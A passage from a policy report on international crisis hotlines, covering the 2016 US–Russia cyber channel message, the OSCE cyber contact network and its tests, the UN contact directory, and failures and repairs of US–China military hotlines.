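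The link through the Centers had a clear advantage over the OSCE's list because its permanent staff and frequent tests made it unlikely that a message would get lost when an official changed jobs. However, neither the presidents' joint statement nor the White House's summary sets a deadline for a substantive reply or commits the governments to investigating what the other side reports. The staff at a Center can confirm within minutes that a message has arrived, but the answer has to come from other agencies, as it does in the OSCE network.

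### October 2016

For more than three years, neither government used the cyber channel through the Centers. The United States first used it on 31 October 2016, eight days before its presidential election. The Senate Intelligence Committee gives the most detailed public account of the exchange in the third volume of its report on Russian interference in that election, where it calls the channel the "cyber hotline".

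By then the US had already complained to Russia several times. On 4 August CIA director John Brennan raised the interference in a phone call with the head of the FSB, Russia's security service. Secretary of State John Kerry also delivered a warning during a meeting arranged for other business. On 5 September Obama confronted Putin at a summit in Hangzhou, China, with only their interpreters present. On 7 October national security adviser Susan Rice called in the Russian ambassador and gave him a written message from Obama to Putin. The US government publicly blamed Russia for the hacking the same day. About a week later the ambassador returned with Putin's response, which Rice described as "denial and obfuscation".

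Rice told the committee that the administration also used the cyber channel because Russian officials often objected that Washington was not sending its messages through the standard official channels. The channel offered a way to answer that objection without escalating. She did not think Moscow learned anything essential from the message. In the American view, Obama had already delivered the warning in Hangzhou.

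The message was sent as an email because the line carries text and attachments but not voice, according to NBC Philadelphia. The Senate committee reports that the message referred to the public accusation of 7 October and to the scanning of election systems in American states. In two sentences quoted by NBC, the United States told Moscow that the rules of international law, among them those on armed conflict, also cover what states do in cyberspace, and that it expected Russia to keep to them. A senior intelligence official told NBC that the message was "muddled" because it drew no clear line and named no consequences. When the story came out, the White House confirmed in a statement that it had contacted Moscow about attacks on "U.S. state election-related systems", according to a New York Times article reprinted by the Election Law Blog.

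Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, played the matter down. According to VOA's *Kremlin*, he called the "red phone" in press reports an ordinary closed line that heads of state use to talk. That description does not fit the Centers' link, which has never been a telephone line between presidents.

The two governments exchanged eight messages, four in each direction, but only three had any substance. After its first message, the United States sent technical information about the malicious activity. Moscow replied that it had no connection with the activity and that some of it had hit Russia too. The other five messages were presumably receipts and procedural notes.

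Oleg Khramov, a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, said in 2017 that the first American request was a "vaguely-worded" document that repeated media reports (The Moscow Times, *Russia Reveals U.S. Appeals for Help in Election Hacking Investigation*, 2017). He said a second request with specific internet addresses arrived in early 2017, and that Russia gave "exhaustive answers" but Washington never followed up. Nikolai Murashov, a deputy head of Russia's national centre for computer incidents, said in 2018 that Russia had sent its answer before President Trump took office, and offered to publish the correspondence if the Americans agreed (The Moscow Times, *Russia Ready to Publish Correspondence on Alleged U.S. Election Interference, Official Says*, 2018).

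The American and Russian accounts agree that a general message came first, technical details followed, and Russia then replied. Khramov's complaint that the first message was vague resembles the one that the American intelligence official made to NBC. Murashov said that the request of 31 October concerned the hacking of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), according to Fox Business' *Russian official offers to unveil correspondence with US*, while the White House mentioned only state election systems. The accounts may differ because the message, as the Senate committee described it, referred both to the scanning of state systems and to the statement of 7 October, which blamed Russia for hacking the DNC. Without the full text of the messages, outsiders cannot judge whether the Russian answers were as exhaustive as Khramov and Murashov claimed.

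The exchange is good evidence that the line worked technically. The message reached an office that could deal with it, Russian specialists looked at the data, and an answer came back. The warning got through the first five of the seven steps that a warning must pass, but failed at the sixth because neither government believed the other.

This was partly because the message was a warning, whereas the presidents had created the channel for inquiries about incidents that one side might misread. In October 2016 the US government had already announced who it held responsible, and it wanted Russia to stop. *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016), a post on a blog about government communications, argues that the channel was an odd choice for such a warning and that a call between the foreign ministers on their own secure line might have suited it better. The post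 suggests that officials wanted a written message because the exact wording mattered, and that they considered the leaders' hotline too dramatic.

The Centers can transmit a message in minutes, but Washington sent this one 24 days after the public accusation and almost two months after Obama had spoken to Putin. Rice recalled that the intelligence agencies needed longer than the White House had hoped to reach a unified conclusion about the interference, and a faster hotline would not have shortened that work.

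It is uncertain whether the warning had any effect on Russia. Rice believed that Russia could have done more before the election and chose not to, partly because of American deterrence, though she admitted that nobody could be completely sure. Even if she is right, the effect of the cyber channel cannot be separated from that of the administration's other measures. The message of 31 October was the last of at least five warnings, and the administration had also threatened economic consequences and helped the states secure their election systems.

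The exchange also gave both governments material for the public argument. Washington could say that it had used the official channel, and Moscow could say that it had answered and that the Americans had lost interest. On 9 December 2016, less than six weeks after the first message, the foreign ministers of the OSCE states, including those of the United States and Russia, reaffirmed their commitment to the sixteen measures. The two governments' continued support despite the dispute suggests that the measures required little of them.

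### The ransomware talks and the break of 2022

In 2021, the two governments tried a different kind of contact to discuss ransomware, malicious software that criminals use to lock up a victim's data and demand payment. Khramov, who held the rank that the 2013 agreement had named for the Russian end of the voice line, led the Russian team. Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber issues, led the American one.

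*Russia's Cyber Diplomacy*, a chapter from the PIR Center, a Russian research institute, reports that these talks soon had results. By September 2021 the two countries had resumed cooperation under a 1999 treaty on legal assistance in criminal cases, which had been practically frozen for years. The United States sent material that Russian investigators had lacked, and the Russian authorities began to act against several groups, including Evil Corp, TrickBot and REvil. This account is favourable to Moscow, since it implies that only a lack of American evidence had held the Russian police back.

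The talks had an easier task than the hotline had in 2016, because both governments could blame private criminals and neither had to admit ordering anything. The first call on the US–Chinese presidential hotline, about India's nuclear tests, had been easy for a similar reason. If criminals stole an AI system and caused an incident, the governments might treat it as ordinary crime at first, but only until one suspected the other of helping them.

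Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the talks ended within weeks. Khramov said in April that Washington had announced it was closing the channel, according to TASS's *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity*. He said this happened after Russia had eliminated REvil and sent the White House proposals for protecting critical infrastructure in both countries. Later that year, Oleg Syromolotov, a deputy foreign minister, told TASS that the Americans had given no explanation.

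All of these statements come from Russian officials. Washington's reasons are less well documented, but the invasion is the most likely one. Talks between the White House and the Kremlin about protecting power grids and pipelines would have been hard to continue while Russia was attacking Ukraine.

The governments also disagreed about what such contacts were for. In Newsweek's *Interview by Acting Director of the Department of International Information Security* (2022), Artur Lyukmanov, a Russian foreign ministry official, accused the United States of "political attribution". He wanted the competent agencies of both countries to investigate incidents directly together, without what he called unsubstantiated assessments. The 2016 exchange suggests a difficulty with this proposal. Washington sent technical data, and Moscow examined it and denied everything. Under Lyukmanov's approach, the United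 States would have had to investigate jointly with the government it suspected.

It is not entirely clear what the United States closed in March 2022. In his first statement, Khramov spoke of a communication channel. In December 2025 he described it as a working group of the Russian Security Council and the US National Security Council, according to Interfax's *Russia-U.S. cybersecurity cooperation could resume with relevant resolve from Washington* (2025). Washington most likely ended the 2021 talks and left the 2013 link through the Centers in place. The Centers were still exchanging arms-control notices in 2022, so they still had the equipment and staff.

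In June 2026 the Russian foreign ministry said that the hotlines between Russia and the United States were still working, according to Москва 24's *В МИД РФ заявили, что горячие линии между Россией и США продолжают* (2026). The ministry was speaking of strategic stability in general and did not mention cyber incidents, but a message about one could probably still reach Moscow through the Centers. However, the specialists who would have to discuss it lost regular contact in 2022. Khramov said in December 2025 that cooperation against cybercriminals could resume under the 1999 treaty if Washington wanted it.

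## 2017–2026: How the OSCE's contact network works in practice

In December 2017 the foreign ministers of the OSCE states agreed to focus on carrying out the sixteen existing cyber measures, and the states have adopted no new ones since. Much of the work has gone into measure 8, under which governments name points of contact for cyber incidents. The OSCE Secretariat tests these contacts, rehearses incidents with them and brings them together every year. However, *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Pleil, 2025), a study for interface, a European think tank, found that no government had yet used measure 3, on consultations, in a real case.

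### Who is on the list

The Secretariat's Transnational Threats Department in Vienna keeps the list of diplomats and technical experts on a password-protected website. The OSCE (2022) told a UN working group on cyber security that, in the Secretariat's experience, officials feel confident leaving personal contact details there because the site is closed to outsiders. A personal number can matter a great deal, since measure 8 does not require governments to staff a desk at night.

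About 60% of OSCE states had named a contact in 2015. The number of states with a contact reached 54 by early 2019, according to the German journal Ethik und Militär (2019), and 56 in 2020, where it has stayed. The OSCE credits its own outreach and training for the increase.

The people on the list change. Emina Merdan of the Bosnian foreign ministry had only just joined the network when she went on a study visit to the Netherlands, according to the OSCE. She headed her ministry's department for the European Union, so handling cyber incidents was presumably one of several duties.

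### Communication checks

The Secretariat first sent the contacts a test message in November 2016, and 48 of the 57 states responded. The fastest response took 6 minutes and the median was 14 hours and 11 minutes, according to an OSCE infographic. If the median covers only the states that responded, 33 of the 57 had not answered by then. Many of the responses would have come too late in the power-grid case described at the start.

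The OSCE does not appear to have published response times for any later check. The Secretariat reports anonymised results to the states, and Pleil says only that the response rate is good overall.

The checks now usually take place twice a year. In the simplest kind, contacts have 24 hours to confirm that their details are correct. In a harder kind, they receive a description of a fictional cross-border incident and have 48 hours to deal with it. They may have to fill in a standard form, consult other agencies at home or work with a contact in another country.

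In its exercises, the Secretariat also asks contacts to confirm receipt of an email, ideally within 24 hours, and then to send a substantive reply, usually within 72 hours. The OSCE (2023) told the UN working group that confirming receipt itself builds confidence, because the sender knows that the message has arrived and that someone is working on a reply. A contact can normally confirm receipt without asking a minister, because doing so doesn't commit the government to anything.

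These intervals are long for a crisis channel, especially compared with the tests run every two hours at the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. If an OSCE contact leaves the day after a check and the government forgets to report the change, up to six months may pass before the next check reveals the mistake.

A state that passes a simple check has a working address and someone who reads the messages sent to it. A state that does well in a harder check probably also has a contact who knows which agencies to call. The checks therefore cover the fourth and fifth of the seven steps that a warning must pass (reaching the right office and getting an answer). But the message comes from the Secretariat, which accuses nobody, so answering it carries no political risk. A contact whose government is accused of cutting off a neighbour's electricity would need instructions before replying, and might be told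 not to reply.

Anonymity also limits the value of the checks. The Secretariat's report shows how many states answered, but not whether a particular rival did, so a foreign ministry that wants to know whether Moscow's contact answers has to write to Moscow itself. The rule probably encourages states to take part, because they aren't embarrassed if they fail.

### Meetings and visits

The contacts first met in Vienna in 2019. During the pandemic the Secretariat held online sessions instead, on subjects that the contacts had suggested. Attendance at the annual meetings has fallen recently:

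| Meeting | Participants | States represented |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth, June 2024 | 86 | 51 |
| Fifth, June 2025 | 69 | 41 |
| Sixth, June 2026 | 63 | 41 |

The OSCE has not explained why ten fewer states attended in 2025 than in 2024. The drop may reflect travel costs or competing events as easily as a loss of interest, and the contacts who did not attend may still answer messages.

At the 2024 meeting, Szilvia Tóth, the OSCE's cyber security officer, called the network "a living community of cyber practitioners" rather than a virtual phonebook, according to the OSCE. But although nearly every state has named a contact, the network still has "significant untapped potential", according to *Strengthening the Work of the Confidence-Building Measure 8 Point of Contact*, the OSCE's description of the project that supports it. In 2025 participants discussed how diplomats and technical experts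 within the same country could work together better, and in 2026 they looked for ways to make the existing mechanisms better known, the OSCE reported. Both discussions suggest that some governments would still have trouble combining a technical and a diplomatic response.

The Secretariat also arranges study visits. In 2019 contacts from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Mongolia met their counterparts in the Czech Republic and Slovakia. On a later visit to the Netherlands, contacts from Eastern Europe, South-Eastern Europe and the South Caucasus learned how the Dutch government attributes cyber operations, then worked out possible diplomatic responses to an incident.

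One purpose of the project was to arrange visits between states that are not "like-minded", according to Cybil Portal's *OSCE CBM8 Crisis Prevention and Communications Network*. Pleil reports that some took place. Such visits could help most where governments trust each other least, because an official who has met a counterpart can better judge whether a slow reply reflects evasion or bureaucracy, though this benefit lasts only while both stay in their jobs.

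### From a list to a crisis procedure

Besides a list of names, officials need to know what to send, which line to use and what to ask for. In 2017 the OSCE's working group on cyber security began to combine measures 3 (consultations), 8 (contacts) and 13 (protected channels) into what Radicevic (2018), in *Promoting Cyber Stability between States*, calls a crisis consultation mechanism.

Radicevic illustrates the idea with an attack on the energy network of State A, which sees unusual traffic coming from State B. State A compares the attack with what State B has told the OSCE about its cyber capabilities and policies. If the two do not match, it becomes more likely that someone routed the attack through State B or launched it without the government's knowledge. Meanwhile, the contacts exchange information and plan a joint response.

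The first step is the weakest, because a government planning a secret attack would be very unlikely to have told its target about the capability required. The exchange between the contacts is more useful, because State B can examine servers that State A cannot reach.

Several states then volunteered to work out the practical details of individual measures, under a scheme called "Adopt-a-CBM" that began in 2018. Germany and Switzerland took on measure 3 and wrote procedures for requesting information and consultations after an incident. The United States took on measure 13. The states now have nine message templates, including forms for reporting an incident, requesting information, expressing concern and seeking consultations.

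The states can also send messages more securely through the OSCE Communications Network, a computer system that links their capitals. In 2017 they approved it for cyber matters, which partly made up for the lack of a protected channel in the measures. Pleil reports that most states are now connected, but only some use the network regularly for information about threats.

In the power-grid case, the foreign ministry could therefore use this network to send a standard incident report and a request for consultations, if both countries were connected. The recipient would know whether the message was a warning, a question or a protest. A standard form might also have made the US message to Russia in October 2016 clearer.

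In 2024 the states tested the consultation procedure in a tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through an imaginary incident. A follow-up in 2025 was more realistic because it also involved the points of contact, the Communications Network and the templates. Pleil calls the first exercise successful and says the participating states engaged constructively. The exercises address Wray's worry that contacts might not know how to handle a call.

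### How far states carry out the measures

Pleil's study covers cyber confidence-building measures in six organisations, including the OSCE, the United Nations, the Organization of American States (OAS) and the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security forum for Asia and the Pacific. She examined documents and interviewed experts, then compared the wording of each measure with what states had observably done. She gave each measure one of four ratings: "not implemented", "implemented, but not widely", "widely implemented", or not enough data.

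She also distinguishes explicit from implicit implementation. A government that names a contact is explicitly carrying out measure 8. If a government passes a cybercrime law for domestic reasons, the law may serve the aims of measure 6, but the OSCE can hardly take credit for it. Because of this distinction, the study does not count every improvement in national cyber security as a diplomatic success.

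Pleil rates all four measures that form the OSCE's crisis procedure (3, 8, 10 and 13) as widely implemented. States have been slower to share their views on threats (1), to report what they do for an open and secure internet (4), and to hold regional workshops (12). She found too little information to rate cooperation between national agencies (2).

Pleil bases her rating for measure 3 on the procedures and the exercises, and says that nobody has used the measure in a real case. The rating is therefore evidence that governments have prepared for consultations, but it doesn't show whether a suspected government would agree to them.

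According to the OSCE, 91% of states were carrying out at least one of the sixteen measures in 2017, and that share later rose to 98%. A state could count towards that share by naming a single contact. Radicevic puts average implementation across all the measures in 2017 at only about 40%.

Pleil traces part of the problem to the negotiation of the measures, when negotiators looked for wording that every state could accept and left the practical questions for later. Measures with a concrete product, such as a list of contacts, are also easier to monitor than those that call for openness or cooperation. This helps explain why the network is the OSCE's best-documented cyber measure, and why even its documentation consists mostly of counts.

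Pleil argues that such outputs should not be the only test, because regular dialogue itself builds trust. This is plausible, since the officials in the working group meet up to four times a year and get to know each other's positions. But such trust is hard to measure, and people may not find out whether it exists until a crisis.

### Known uses of the network

A few governments have described real exchanges. The Czech Republic used the network during the COVID-19 pandemic to warn other states about malicious activity against hospitals. Kazakhstan requested information from another state during a cyber incident. Germany has shared information about major incidents since May 2022, including a 2023 attack on Südwestfalen-IT, which provides computer services to local authorities in western Germany.

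France has also reported using the network to reach another state. According to the OSCE (2024), the Secretariat's representative was "delighted" when the French and Kazakh delegations mentioned their cases at the United Nations in March 2024, because the network's manager is "usually not informed about exchanges". Pleil confirms that the Secretariat does not track use of the directory.

The Czech and German messages were warnings that required nothing of the recipients and may have helped them protect their networks. Kazakhstan's request was more demanding, but the other state's name and its answer are not public. No government in these cases is known to have asked another whether it was responsible for an attack.

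### The war in Ukraine

The contact network faced its hardest test when Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. About an hour before the invasion began, a cyberattack disabled modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat, cutting off users in Ukraine and several other European countries. In May the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States publicly blamed Russia for the attack. Under Measure 3, governments outside Ukraine could ask Moscow whether it had also meant to cut off users in their countries.

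There is no public record that any government did so. Pleil found in December 2025 that measure 3 had never been applied in a real case, so the finding covers the invasion. Less is known about measure 8. Germany began actively using the network in May 2022, at a time of heightened tension, but it is not known whether Russian contacts received the German messages or whether Ukraine and Russia exchanged any messages through the network.

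This lack of reports is better evidence about measure 3 than about measure 8. Formal consultations under measure 3 would involve several officials on each side, and the German and Swiss diplomats who developed the procedure would probably hear about them. But two contacts under measure 8 can exchange emails without anyone in Vienna noticing. Governments also chose which cases to disclose, and they have little reason to announce that a message went unanswered, so failures may be missing from the record more often than successes.

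Even if nobody used the network during the invasion, the states had not designed it for that kind of event. Radicevic had already written that the measures "cannot prevent a deliberate international cyber-attack". They are meant for cases in which a government might misread what happened, and by the morning of 24 February Russia's intentions towards Ukraine were clear. The damage outside Ukraine is a better test of the network because the intent behind it was unclear, but governments had little reason to believe a reassuring answer from Moscow that day.

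The war seriously harmed the wider OSCE. Graef (2025), in a policy brief for the European Leadership Network, describes the organisation as in "deep crisis" since the invasion. The states could not agree on a common budget for 2022 and had last approved one in August 2021, according to the OSCE's *Annual Report 2022* (2026). The German Federal Foreign Office complains of a Russian "blockade" of the Vienna Document, the OSCE's agreement on military transparency.

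The cyber work has continued nevertheless. The working group met on 25 November 2025 (OSCE, 2025) and again on 2 June 2026, when guests from Asia, Africa and the Americas observed the session (OSCE, 2026). The OSCE also held its annual cyber conference in Helsinki in the autumn of 2025.

Funding is probably one reason the network has kept running. The communication checks, annual meetings and study visits are part of a project supported by Germany, the Netherlands, the United States and other states, so a dispute over the OSCE's common budget does not have to stop them. The network therefore depends on a few donors. The current project period ends on 31 December 2026.

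The cyber measures also require less of governments than military transparency does. Under the Vienna Document, states accept inspections and give notice of large exercises, and a country at war may see these obligations as a danger to its forces. A country can keep a contact on the cyber list without revealing anything about its operations.

The states had already decided in 2017 to stop adding measures for the time being, so the lack of new ones since the invasion is not clear evidence of damage. But any proposal would now need the consent of both Russia and Ukraine.

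Russia's part in the network is hard to establish because the OSCE publishes how many states attend the contacts' meetings but does not name them all. Russia probably still has a contact on the list, since the list covered 56 states both before and after the invasion. A Russian withdrawal would have lowered that total unless the one missing state had joined in the meantime. People outside the network do not know whether the Russian contact answers communication checks or would answer a Ukrainian message.

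### The UN's global directory

In May 2024 the United Nations opened a similar directory for all its members, an idea that came out of its 2021–2025 working group on cyber security. According to Digital Watch's *Confidence building measures (CBMs)*, Germany considered contact points the basis for other confidence-building measures, and Russia treated them as an immediate follow-up to an earlier UN invitation to share information. Both governments could therefore support the directory, as they had at the OSCE.

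The OSCE's experience influenced the design of the global list. Its Secretariat objected to an early suggestion that regional lists might feed into it automatically, partly because the databases might not work together, and welcomed a revised proposal. In June 2023 the Secretariat surveyed its own contacts anonymously, asking whether they would agree to the automatic transfer of their details and whether their governments would name the same people for both lists (OSCE, 2023). When the UN asked for nominations, the Secretariat forwarded the request to all its contacts.

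By 19 February 2025, 116 states had joined the UN directory and named nearly 300 contacts, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025). This was 60% of the UN's members, the same share that the OSCE had reached two years after adopting measure 8. The UN reached that share in nine months, although many of the governments that joined already had a contact on a regional list.

In December 2024 the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs sent the contacts a test message (a "ping test") and reported that it had gone well. Like a simple OSCE check, the test could show only that the addresses worked. The office then prepared a simulation for March 2025 in which contacts would practise dealing with an incident. Delegates from Mauritius, Thailand and Kazakhstan also wanted standard message templates, which the OSCE states already had.

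In early 2025 governments still disagreed about where to place confidence-building measures in the permanent UN body that would replace the working group. Egypt wanted a separate group for them, while others preferred to discuss them in groups on broader subjects. The working group finished in July 2025 with a report that all states accepted, and the new body, called the Global Mechanism, has since begun work. At their meeting in June 2026, the OSCE contacts spent much of the first day discussing the Global Mechanism and its possible links with regional measures.

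A government in both networks now has to keep its contacts up to date on two lists, and may have named different people on each. Another government contacting it in an emergency has to choose one list or write to the contacts on both. The OSCE list has the advantage of ten years of checks and meetings, while the UN list includes countries outside Europe, North America and Central Asia.

The ASEAN Regional Forum also has a directory of cyber contacts. According to Pleil, the forum adopted a work plan on cyber security in 2015, began carrying it out in 2018 and relies mainly on workshops. The United States and China both belong to the forum and to the United Nations, but China is not a member of the OSCE.

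## 2020–2026: The US–China defence line, unanswered calls and repairs

In a military emergency, the United States and China still depend on the channels they set up between 1998 and 2015. In October 2020, officers on both sides used their contacts to calm Chinese fears of an American attack. In February 2023, the Chinese defence minister refused an American call about a balloon. The two militaries have since restored most of their regular contacts. In September 2026, they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, but they had not announced a signing by early December.

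### The Milley calls

In the autumn of 2020, Beijing saw a series of American actions as signs of a possible plan to attack Chinese outposts in the South China Sea, according to Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022). Rumours of such an attack also circulated publicly days before the US presidential election. On 28 and 29 October, the two militaries held the first meeting of a Crisis Communications Working Group by teleconference and agreed to speed up talks in a potential crisis, according to The Star's *China-US tension* (2020).

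On 30 October 2020, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the highest-ranking American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng. He called Li again on 8 January 2021, two days after rioters stormed the US Capitol. Milley testified that he made both calls because "concerning intelligence" had led American officials to believe the Chinese were worried about an American attack, according to Good Morning America (2021). He told senators he was certain that President Trump did not intend one. PBS quoted his message to Li as "Stay calm, steady, and de-escalate. We are not going to attack you."

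As chief of staff of the US Army, Milley had met Li in Beijing in 2016, and the two had spoken in December 2019 and April 2020, according to CNN's *Memos from Milley Show Timeline of Communications* (2021). This earlier contact may have made Milley's reassurance easier for Li to believe.

Crisis Group credits American officials with helping to defuse the tension of 2020 through defence channels. The first call's contribution is hard to judge, because the absence of an attack would have calmed Beijing after a while anyway. Ten weeks later Milley thought he had to repeat the message, so either the first call had not removed Beijing's fear or new events had revived it.

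Milley also learned of the fear from American intelligence, rather than from a Chinese officer asking what the United States was planning. With poorer intelligence, he might not have known that a denial was needed.

Milley's calls became public in September 2021 in *Peril*, a book by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa. The book described the calls as "secret" and claimed that Milley had promised to warn China first if he were ordered to attack, according to DW's *US General defends calls with Chinese military* (2021). Republicans criticized him over the calls at a Senate hearing called to discuss Afghanistan.

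Milley replied that before and after both calls he had coordinated with the staffs of Defense Secretary Mark Esper and his acting successor, Christopher Miller, and with other agencies. *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders*, his memo to the Senate, places the calls within the Pentagon's yearly guidance for contacts with China. He denied offering a warning. "I'm not going to tip off any enemy," he told a House committee, according to Task & Purpose (2021). If his account of the coordination is right, he had the authority to speak, which is the third of the seven steps that a warning must pass. Even so, an officer considering a similar call will know that he may have to defend it in Congress.

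Higher-level contact was much rarer. Crisis Group found that the heads of the two defence ministries had no contact from August 2020 until April 2022. In July 2021 the new US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said in Singapore that he wanted stronger crisis communications with China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Kurt Campbell, the White House coordinator for the Indo-Pacific, wanted Chinese leaders to "rethink their previous ambivalence" about crisis management, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021).

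### What Beijing cancelled in August 2022

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in early August 2022. On 5 August China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) cancelled three military dialogues:

- The theatre commanders' talk, between the officers who run each side's forces in the region. A translation in the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *PRC actions in response to Speaker Pelosi's visit to Taiwan* (2022) describes it as a phone call.
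- The Defense Policy Coordination Talks, in which defence officials discuss policy disputes.
- The meetings under the maritime agreement of 1998, in which officers discuss safety at sea and in the air.

CGTN (2022), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that five other measures suspended climate talks and cooperation on illegal immigration, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime and drugs. Three days later the Chinese defence ministry called the countermeasures "fully reasonable, appropriate and moderate" and a "necessary warning", according to China Daily.

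Beijing did not cancel the Defense Telephone Link, and six months later the Pentagon could still use it to request a call. But the cancelled theatre commanders' call would have connected the people whose ships and aircraft encountered each other, and the two cancelled sets of meetings had given less senior officials regular chances to raise problems before they became serious. Without them, more depended on calls between ministers, which are harder to keep separate from politics.

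Meanwhile, the risk of an accident was rising. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) reports that Chinese forces became more aggressive towards American forces in the region after Pelosi's visit. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times acknowledged that a "misfire" had become more likely.

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Indonesia in November 2022 to resume a range of dialogues. Some had restarted by February 2023, but the defence talks had not, according to NPR's *The Pentagon says China declined a phone call* (2023).

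### The balloon call of February 2023

A large Chinese balloon drifted across the United States for seven days. Washington said it was spying on strategic sites, while Beijing said it was a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research, that had blown off course. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing planned for 5 and 6 February. He told the senior Chinese diplomat Wang Yi that the balloon had violated American sovereignty, so diplomats were still talking while the military channel failed.

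On Saturday 4 February, an American F-22 shot down the balloon with a missile off South Carolina on Biden's orders. Within hours Austin asked for a secure call with the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, but Wei declined. Austin had hoped to explain the action and ease tensions, according to *'It just rang'*, an Associated Press report (Knickmeyer, 2023).

On Monday China lodged a formal complaint with the US embassy in Beijing. On Tuesday a Pentagon spokesman, Brigadier General Pat Ryder, made the refusal public, saying, "Unfortunately, the PRC [People's Republic of China] has declined our request." He did not say in his statement what time China refused, so it is unclear how quickly Beijing replied.

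On Thursday Ely Ratner, the assistant defense secretary responsible for the region, told a Senate committee that the difficulty of reaching the Chinese military in a crisis was "really dangerous". The Chinese foreign ministry had at first referred questions about the refusal to the defence ministry, which explained it publicly late that Thursday, about five days after the request. A defence ministry spokesperson said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue and that shooting down the balloon had "seriously violated international norms", according to an updated version of Knickmeyer's story, Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline*.

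The rules of the telephone link allow either side to refuse a call, so China did not break them by declining. The ministry said it had declined because it objected to American conduct. It did not suggest that Wei had been unavailable or that it had needed time to find out what had happened.

The call might not have changed much. By Saturday evening both governments knew whose balloon it was and who had destroyed it. They disagreed about its purpose, and Wei was unlikely to tell Austin it was a spy balloon. A Chinese message several days earlier could have been more useful. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Balloon burst hopes for US-China trust-building*, Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, asked why officials in Beijing had not told the Americans, "Sorry, our balloon drifted into your territory." Washington might not have believed this, but it would have had an explanation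 before deciding whether to shoot the balloon down.

The balloon was also an easier case than most, because it had no crew and nobody died. Lyle Morris, who worked on China at the Pentagon from 2019 to 2021, was more worried about another collision like the one off Hainan in 2001, at a time of much greater mistrust. China's refusal to take the American call in 2023 is a bad sign for such a case, but Beijing might respond differently if a pilot were missing and it needed American help to find him.

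### Who said "It just rang"

The headline of Knickmeyer's article, "'It just rang'", quotes a remark about an incident in March 2009, 14 years before the balloon. Chinese vessels had surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea and demanded that it leave. "No one answered. It just rang," recalled Kristen Gunness, a RAND analyst who was advising the head of the US Navy at the time. American and Chinese military officials eventually spoke, about 24 hours later. Because the article opened with the balloon and explained the quote only further down, many readers will probably have thought that nobody in Beijing answered the phone during the balloon incident.

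Her memory is hard to reconcile with Kan's report for Congress, which states that Defense Secretary Gates did not use the telephone link during that incident. Both accounts can be true if a less senior official placed the call or if it went over another line.

Other reports in 2023 blurred the difference further. The Christian Science Monitor wrote that the Pentagon often hears only "an extended ring tone" when it calls during a crisis. The Express Tribune reported that the phone lines "went silent" after the balloon. Ratner may have added to the confusion by telling the senators that the PLA was "not answering that call" when he was talking about American efforts to open more lines of communication.

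David Sedney, the former Pentagon official who negotiated the link, said Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for congratulations on Chinese holidays. When the subject was more sensitive, he said, they would reply, "As soon as our leadership is ready to talk, we'll get back to you," and then nothing would happen.

| Outcome | Evidence | What the caller learns |
|---|---|---|
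| Nobody picks up | Gunness, on March 2009 | Nothing, not even whether anyone knows about the call |
| Staff answer and promise to call back | Sedney, on the link's early use | The line works, but nobody with authority is ready to talk |
| The other side refuses | Ryder, on February 2023 | The request arrived, and the other government does not want the conversation |

These failures need different remedies. Regular tests and a permanent duty officer would help when the phone rings unanswered. When staff answer but only promise to call back, because they are not allowed to discuss anything themselves, the two governments would have to let lower-level officials receive and pass on facts. Neither remedy would have helped in February 2023, because the minister, or the leaders above him, had decided against the call.

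Austin could conclude from the refusal that the Chinese ministry was working and had received his request, which he could not have known from an unanswered call. But he still could not give Wei his explanation directly.

### Repairs after Woodside

American officials kept complaining for much of 2023. Ratner said that the Pentagon had sought talks but had not found "a consistently willing partner". Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, replied that communication was useful, but that the United States was asking for talks while trying to suppress China and imposing sanctions.

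The two presidents ended the standoff in November 2023, when they agreed to resume military contacts at a summit in Woodside, near San Francisco. According to Robertson, it took this summit to restart the talks and stop the aggressive Chinese intercepts of American forces. The timing suggests that the order to resume came from the top, since months of Pentagon requests had achieved little.

The contacts resumed one at a time. On 21 December the two countries' top officers, General CQ Brown and General Liu Zhenli, spoke by teleconference, according to China-US Focus. The Defense Policy Coordination Talks resumed in Washington on 8 and 9 January 2024, and the maritime working group met on 3 and 4 April. *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* (Robertson, 2024) reported on 16 April that Austin had then spoken with China's new defence minister, Admiral Dong Jun.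 They met in Singapore around the end of May.

The call between theatre commanders followed in September. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who led US forces in the Indo-Pacific, spoke with the head of the PLA's Southern Theater Command, which is responsible for the South China Sea. All three military dialogues that Beijing had cancelled in August 2022 were now running again. The theatre commanders' talks, the closest of the three to daily operations, had taken two years to return. The Eastern Theater Command is responsible for the area around Taiwan, so the call did not connect Paparo with the officer he would most need to reach in a crisis there.

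Personnel changes made it harder for senior officials to get to know each other as Milley and Li had. Dong was China's third defence minister in three years, during an anti-corruption purge of the military. Robertson also describes the post as largely ceremonial, so a call with the minister may not reach the person who makes the decisions.

The South China Morning Post had warned that security disputes could disrupt the restored contacts if relations became tense. In November 2024, a year after Woodside, Dong declined to meet Austin at a conference in Laos. China cited American arms sales to Taiwan. In late October, Washington had announced sales of radars worth up to $828 million and air defence systems worth up to $1.16 billion. A senior American official doubted that the sales were the real reason and said Beijing had previously cited sanctions, the balloon and Pelosi's visit.

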